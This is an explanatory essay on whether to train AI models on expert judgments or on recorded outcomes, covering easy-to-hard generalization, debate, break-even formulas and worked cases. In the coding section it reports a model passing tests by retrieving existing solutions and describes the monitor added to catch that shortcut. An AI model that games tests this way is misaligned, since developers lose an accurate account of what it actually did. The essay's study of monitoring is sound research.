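Instead of relying on experts' answers to hard questions, developers could train a model on easier questions, whose answers are more reliable, and hope that the skill carries over. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) notes that people with doctorates, or studying for them, can get as many as 40% of some difficult science problems wrong. It found that a model shown third-grade problems and their answers did almost as well on college problems as one shown college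 problems. As in weak-to-strong generalization, the examples probably brought out abilities that the model already had from pretraining.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the idea to reward models. It trained an evaluator on the three easiest of five levels of competition mathematics problems, then used the evaluator to reward a model for its work on harder problems. This model did better than models trained on all five levels with either worked solutions or rewards for correct answers. Recognizing a sound step seems to be much the same skill in easy and hard problems.

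Both studies used hard problems with known answers because the researchers needed those answers to measure success. Moving from easy to hard algebra is a much smaller step than moving from algebra to ethics.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes a more basic problem. Suppose we train a model only on questions that people can answer correctly. It could learn to give the true answer or the answer a person would give. These two rules agree on every training question, so training rewards both equally. They differ on questions that people get wrong, which include many of the questions where we would most want the model's help.

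### Are models falling behind on open-ended work?

Developers have trained recent models heavily on tasks with verifiers. If the resulting skills carried over fully, models should be improving just as fast at tasks without verifiers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think models are improving more slowly at those tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

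Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. Among other failings, the agents had a poor sense of what makes research good enough to publish.

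Two papers are a small sample, and their authors may have favored their own approach. One round of tests also can't show that the gap is growing, though the researchers plan to repeat the tests. A reader of Kapoor and colleagues' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, objected that the software running the agent, rather than the underlying model, might cause some failures, such as budgeting time badly or not stopping exploration at the right time. If so, better software might fix them without new training.

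In the same project's first experiment, however, according to daily.dev, an agent built a breathing exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store almost unaided, for about $1,000 and with only two errors. The task was long and had plenty of real-world complications, so those alone don't prevent agents from succeeding. But the result doesn't contradict the claim about open-ended tasks, because whether Apple publishes an app is easy to check. The forecasting bots that caught up with professionals don't contradict it either, because every forecast eventually gets an outcome.

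The training experiments challenge this more directly. A few hundred ratings made a model much better at judging philosophical critiques, and a few thousand made Haiku's research plans score much higher. Part of the gap may therefore exist because developers have trained models so little on open-ended tasks. In both experiments, though, the model improved by the standards of the judge it had learned from, which is an easier test than producing a paper that independent experts would accept.

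### Helping people judge what they couldn't judge alone

Developers could use AI to make people better judges instead of training a model to answer in their place. *Imitative Generalisation*, which is based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, proposes one way to do this. In its example, the task is to label photos of dogs by breed. Every husky in the labeled photos stands on snow, but some huskies in the unlabeled photos stand on grass. A network trained on the labeled photos may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky", and then mislabel the huskies on grass.

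The proposal is to search for written instructions that people could use to label the photos. Each set of instructions gets a score:

score = log(how plausible people find the instructions) + sum of log(probability that a person following them gives each correct label).

Models learn to imitate people's judgments of how plausible the instructions are and how well they fit the labeled photos, so the search can try far more instructions than people could read. People then use the best instructions to label the new photos, and a final model learns from those labels. "Huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves" fits the labeled photos as well as the rule about white pixels, and it is chosen because people find it far more plausible.

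Labeled data can still outweigh people's expectations. Suppose people find one rule 1,000 times as plausible as another, but a person following the less plausible rule would give each correct label a probability of 90%, while a person following the more plausible one would give it 60%. After 18 photos, the less plausible rule's better fit outweighs the difference in plausibility. The method could therefore correct a mistake that all the experts share, as long as the labeled data reveal it.

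The instructions are much like the information about the task that helped judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, except that a machine would find them. For a pension reform, they might be an account of how people respond to incentives, fitted to many earlier reforms. Experts would read this account before judging the new proposal.

No one has shown that this works at scale, and *Imitative Generalisation* presents the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is difficult, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. It would be hard, for instance, to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. People could instead be given a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but someone would have to make sure the notes are true. For example, a snow detector mislabeled "husky detector" would still work perfectly on the original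 photos.

In another approach, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who made the better case. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of choosing a vacation, with one system recommending Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. You can follow this exchange even if you hadn't thought of the passport yourself. Debate is meant to make misleading arguments lose, because the opponent can expose them. The graders Wen and colleagues studied had no opponent to help them when a model argued for a wrong answer.

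Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. People who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who didn't read one. But the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, a check that isn't available in a debate about ethics or the distant future.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse. Someone who changes their mind when shown their own bias will end up less biased, while someone who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed will reward whichever system confirms them. The paper presents this as an intuition and calls for experiments with people. Developers can test judges on questions with known answers, but a good score there doesn't guarantee good judgment on questions where no one has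 ever had feedback.

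## How should one choose between the three for a given task?

Training on outcomes can correct a judge's bias, but only if there are enough outcomes. For a simple weighted sum of cues, we can calculate how many it takes to beat imitation.

### How many outcomes does it take to overtake the judge?

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) derives a general break-even point between learning from outcomes and learning from a teacher. To apply this result to the bootstrapping studies, which the paper does not do, the calculation below rewrites it in the terms of the lens model.

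Scale the criterion so that its variance is 1, and let error mean the average squared difference between prediction and criterion on new cases. Predicting the average every time then gives an error of 1. A weighted sum of k cues fitted to n outcomes has an expected error of

(1 − Re²) · (1 + k / (n − k − 1)).

Re measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the criterion, so the first factor is the error that even perfect weights would leave. The fraction is the cost of estimating k weights from n cases, and it shrinks as outcomes accumulate. A model of the judge has an error of

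1 − G²·Re²,

where G measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones. This error doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. The two errors are equal when

n = k + 1 + k·(1 − Re²) / (Re²·(1 − G²)).

Goldberg's task had 11 cues and an Re of 0.46.

| Whose judgments the model copies | Validity of the model | G | Outcomes needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist with the least accurate model | 0.16 | 0.35 | 59 |
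| Typical psychologist | 0.31 | 0.68 | 88 |
| Psychologist with the most accurate model | 0.43 | 0.93 | 337 |
| An imaginary, even better judge | 0.44 | 0.95 | 432 |

A formula fitted to outcomes needs about a tenth of the 861 patients Goldberg had to beat the typical model of an expert's judgment. With fewer than about 53 outcomes, the formula would do worse than predicting the average for everyone.

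The number of outcomes needed can vary a lot within one task. In Goldberg's sample of 181 patients, where the psychologists' weights were poor, about 46 outcomes would have been enough. In the sample of 92, where their weights were good, it would have taken roughly 300.

Nobody can calculate G without outcomes, but a rough guess is often enough to choose. With 1,000 outcomes and Goldberg's 11 cues, imitation would beat training on outcomes only if G were above about 0.98, which is implausible for any judge in these studies.

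Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue would require 165 to 220 patients here, about twice as many as the 88 in the table. But his rule is for beating equal weights, which usually predict better than a model of the judge. The same calculation works for any fixed formula, with its validity in place of G·Re. For the Illinois grades, equal weights reached 0.60, and the best weights would reach about 0.64 after correcting for overfitting. The break-even point is then about 130 students, or 13 per cue. Dawes had only 90 students, and equal weights did predict better than fitted weights.

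The calculation assumes that the cues follow bell curves, that the judge has rated enough cases to estimate the judge's weights accurately, and that the model's predictions are on the right scale. With fewer ratings, the model of the judge would be worse, so training on outcomes would overtake it with fewer cases. With skewed cues, training on outcomes would need more cases, because a few extreme ones can distort the fitted weights. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) finds that skewed cues reduce a study's efficiency by about a quarter with 100 cases and ten cues. A similar loss in Goldberg's task would raise the break-even point from 88 cases to about 114.

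Scale matters only if we need the predicted values themselves. If we only need to rank cases, as when choosing which proposals to fund, it doesn't matter if a fitted formula exaggerates the differences between them. The formula would then match the typical psychologist's model after roughly 47 outcomes, so the 88 gives only the order of magnitude.

### Mixing the two labels

Developers don't have to switch from one label to the other at the break-even point. Sudjianto and Burakov also work out the best mixture, in which the training target for each case is a weighted average of the outcome and the teacher's prediction. If the teacher is a noiseless model of the judge, its best weight is

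E / (E + B),

where E is the extra error from estimating the weights, (1 − Re²)·k/(n − k − 1), and B is the error from the judge's bias, Re²·(1 − G²). For the typical psychologist, the judge's share would be 81% with 30 outcomes, 50% with 88 and 8% with 861. At the break-even point, an equal mixture halves the avoidable error of either method alone. Calculating the best share requires knowing G, but a developer could instead try several shares and compare them on outcomes kept out of training.

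### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Suppose a hospital wants to predict who needs care but has recorded only the cost of care, a proxy for need. Let H be the correlation between the weighted sum that best predicts cost and the one that best predicts need. With unlimited data, a model trained on cost predicts need with a validity of H·Re, while the model of the judge reaches G·Re. Training on the proxy therefore gives better predictions only if H is larger than G.

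With limited data, the break-even point also depends on how well the cues predict the proxy, which we can call Rp:

n = k + 1 + k·H²·(1 − Rp²) / (Rp²·(H² − G²)).

This extension of the calculation assumes the developer has put the predictions on the true criterion's scale. If H is 0.8 and Rp is 0.6, the proxy overtakes Goldberg's typical psychologist after about 82 cases, slightly sooner than the true diagnoses would, because an easily predicted proxy can be quick to learn from. But validity with this proxy would never exceed 0.37, and the proxy would never overtake a judge with a G of 0.95.

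More proxy data can't reveal H, so someone has to measure the true criterion for at least a small sample, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared predicted costs with patients' illnesses.

The choice can also differ between groups of cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that labeling a group with experts' decisions instead of recorded outcomes reduces the expected labeling error if the decisions match the true criterion more often than the outcomes do in that group.

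### What the calculation leaves out

A large network has far more adjustable weights than most tasks have outcomes, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. Plain regression can have this problem too. Tipton reanalyzed a study that predicted personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use in 624 people. Ordinary fitting could not be expected to do better than predicting the average for everyone, but a method that shrinks the weights toward zero could. Pretraining helps a network in a similar way, by giving it useful features before it is trained on any outcomes.

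Sudjianto and Burakov tested the general pattern on small language models that predicted whether companies would pay customers who complained about a credit card. The teacher was a simple formula fitted to complaints from 2015 to 2018. They trained one model on the teacher's probabilities for 64,000 later complaints, and another on what the companies actually did. The test counted a missed payout as four times as bad as a needless check. With errors weighted this way, the first model's total was almost exactly the same as the teacher's, while the second model's was 8% lower. Because the teacher was a formula, it had no noise for a student to remove. The second model also learned from more recent decisions, which may explain part of its advantage. Each model was trained only once.

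Three other things can move the break-even point for a large network:

- **Exploration.** The calculation uses a fixed set of past cases. A model that tries its own solutions creates new outcomes and may find methods no judge would have used, which favors training on outcomes.
- **Gaming.** The calculation assumes that nobody changes the cases to get better scores. Under over-optimization, H falls as training continues, so a proxy that beat the judge at first may end up worse.
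- **Cues nobody has listed.** A network reading raw X-rays can find signs that the experts' grades ignore. But experts may also notice things in person that no record contains.

Process supervision doesn't need a separate calculation when people label the steps, because those labels are judgments too. It helps when people judge small steps more accurately than whole cases, which amounts to raising G. It also helps when outcomes arrive too late or when a model can get a good result by unacceptable means.

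The table applies this to three tasks.

| Task | Start with | Add | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a test suite | Imitating good solutions | Rewards for passing the tests | How the model passed them |
| Emergency triage | Urgency ratings that several experts agree on | Outcomes known for nearly every patient | A random sample of patients rated low-risk |
| Research proposals | Reviewers' criticism and separate scores | Checks on single steps, then project results | A few proposals funded at random |

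### Code with a test suite

A test suite can score as many attempts as the developer has the compute to run, which is usually enough, so the main question is whether the tests reward what the user wants. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool but cover only part of the user's intent. Model judges can cover more of it but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too slow for training.

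The first step is to remove faulty tasks. Some of the team's programming tasks had unclear instructions, or tests that checked requirements missing from the instructions. These faults were much more common in tasks that no attempt solved, so a task that looks impossibly hard may just be faulty.

The next step is to check how the model passes the tests. In about 4% of attempts, Qwen's model retrieved an existing solution instead of writing one. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on the tests alone would reinforce retrieving solutions. The team added a monitor that checked the commands the model ran, the files it opened and the websites it visited, and penalized suspicious patterns. They regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

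| Average over three programming benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the worse model. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor was used to penalize shortcuts and to measure them. Any shortcut it missed was counted as a legitimate pass, so someone should also check a sample of passing solutions by hand.

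Users' replies can reveal problems that tests miss, but mostly through complaints. In the team's records of engineers working with a coding assistant, 20% of replies after the opening request were negative and only 3.5% were positive.

### Emergency triage

Hospitals have many records of triage nurses deciding quickly how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor, but not all of these decisions are worth imitating. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) compares data sets and notes that nurses' first assessments are quite prone to mistakes, while labels that experts agreed on afterward are more reliable. The agreed labels are therefore a better starting point for imitation.

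The experts can use hindsight, but the model must see only what the nurse knew on arrival. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language models in emergency departments, warns that tests often include information recorded later in the visit. This makes models look more accurate than they would be in use.

Outcomes are harder to use because they suffer from selective labels and treatment changes them. Deaths and emergency returns in the following days are better outcomes to add than test results, because hospitals can find most of them even for patients who went home untested.

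De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a one-sided way of combining labels that would suit this task. Nearly everyone who goes to intensive care was an urgent case, but many urgent patients never need intensive care. A hospital could therefore count a patient as urgent if either the outcome or the experts' consistent judgment indicated urgency. A consistent judgment of "not urgent" would then not override a later heart attack, which avoids the worst failure of the two-sided version. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their approach on calls about child abuse, so a hospital would have to test it on patients before using it.

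The most dangerous mistakes are among patients the model rates as low-risk, because staff have little reason to look at those patients again. The hospital could have a senior doctor promptly reassess a random sample of them. If 1% were in danger and the doctor recognized every case, the doctor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. The hospital should also compare missed cases across groups of patients, in case the experts share a prejudice.

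### Research proposals

Dawes discusses a similar problem in graduate admissions, where the real aim is a good career, which nobody can measure until at least 20 years after the degree. He again suggests adding up a few well-chosen cues, such as test scores and past grades.

He also describes a case that suggests who should choose the cues. In the 1970s, people in Denver argued about which bullets the police should use, and each side brought in ballistics experts to defend its choice. Hammond and Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had the experts rate each bullet on those points alone. They weighted the ratings equally and found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure people than the one in use, and the city adopted it. The foundation's board could likewise decide what it values, then ask reviewers to score each proposal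 on those qualities.

The foundation could train its grader to predict these scores and write the reviewers' criticisms. It could also reward steps that a program or statistician can check.

Project results would come much later. With eight scores, an Re of 0.3 and a G of 0.7, the foundation would need about 168 results to beat the reviewers' weights. If it funds 40 projects a year and waits five years for each result, that would take about nine years. If G were 0.9, it would need about 435 results, which would take about 16 years. The foundation can start using the results before then, but with 80 results and a G of 0.7, the best mixture would still give the reviewers about 69% of the weight.

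These figures rely on funded projects being typical of all proposals, which they aren't, so the foundation should still fund a few rejected proposals at random. It should also compare the grader's scores with fresh expert reviews in every funding round, because applicants will learn what earns high scores.

### Why imitation usually comes first

One reason to begin with imitation is that the best mixture gives the judge less weight as outcomes accumulate. Another is that a model needs some early successes to learn from in reinforcement learning. Developers of recent language models follow this order. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short imitation phase that teaches response formats and some reasoning, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two stages, after which the developers train twelve specialists and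 merge them into one model. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this order typically gives the best reported results when developers can train a reliable reward model.

Several research groups had reported that blending imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage worked better than doing one after the other. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to software bugs. The worst made the imitation stage ignore most of each batch of examples, so the blended methods were being compared with badly trained models. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs and compared average scores on mathematics tests.

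| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best blended method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The gap was larger for Llama, whose pretraining included less mathematics. After imitation, Llama started reinforcement learning at about 60% of the possible reward, while the two blended methods that the researchers reran never got above 30%. But on tests outside mathematics, one blended method scored 62.5, compared with 59.9 for the two-stage Qwen model. The study covers only two fairly small models trained on mathematics, and none of these comparisons tested blending after a proper imitation stage. Going back to imitation later can also help, as Cai and colleagues found with problems their models couldn't solve.

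Too much imitation can make later reinforcement learning less effective. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens, with one to five passes of imitation before reinforcement learning. The agent with one pass started with a lower reward but finished with the highest. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided eight training passes between the two methods. One to three passes of imitation gave the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar problems, while reinforcement learning alone did worse. The passes took different amounts of computing, so the best division of a fixed computing budget may differ.

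Developers shouldn't choose a starting model for reinforcement learning only by its score after imitation. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that for one Llama model, this score explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. More imitation raised a Qwen model's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its final score. Short, easy examples also improved early scores more than final ones.

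Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is how well the model predicts worked solutions it didn't see in training, which gets worse when it starts to memorize its examples. The other is how many problems it can solve at least once in many attempts, since reinforcement learning can build on those occasional successes.
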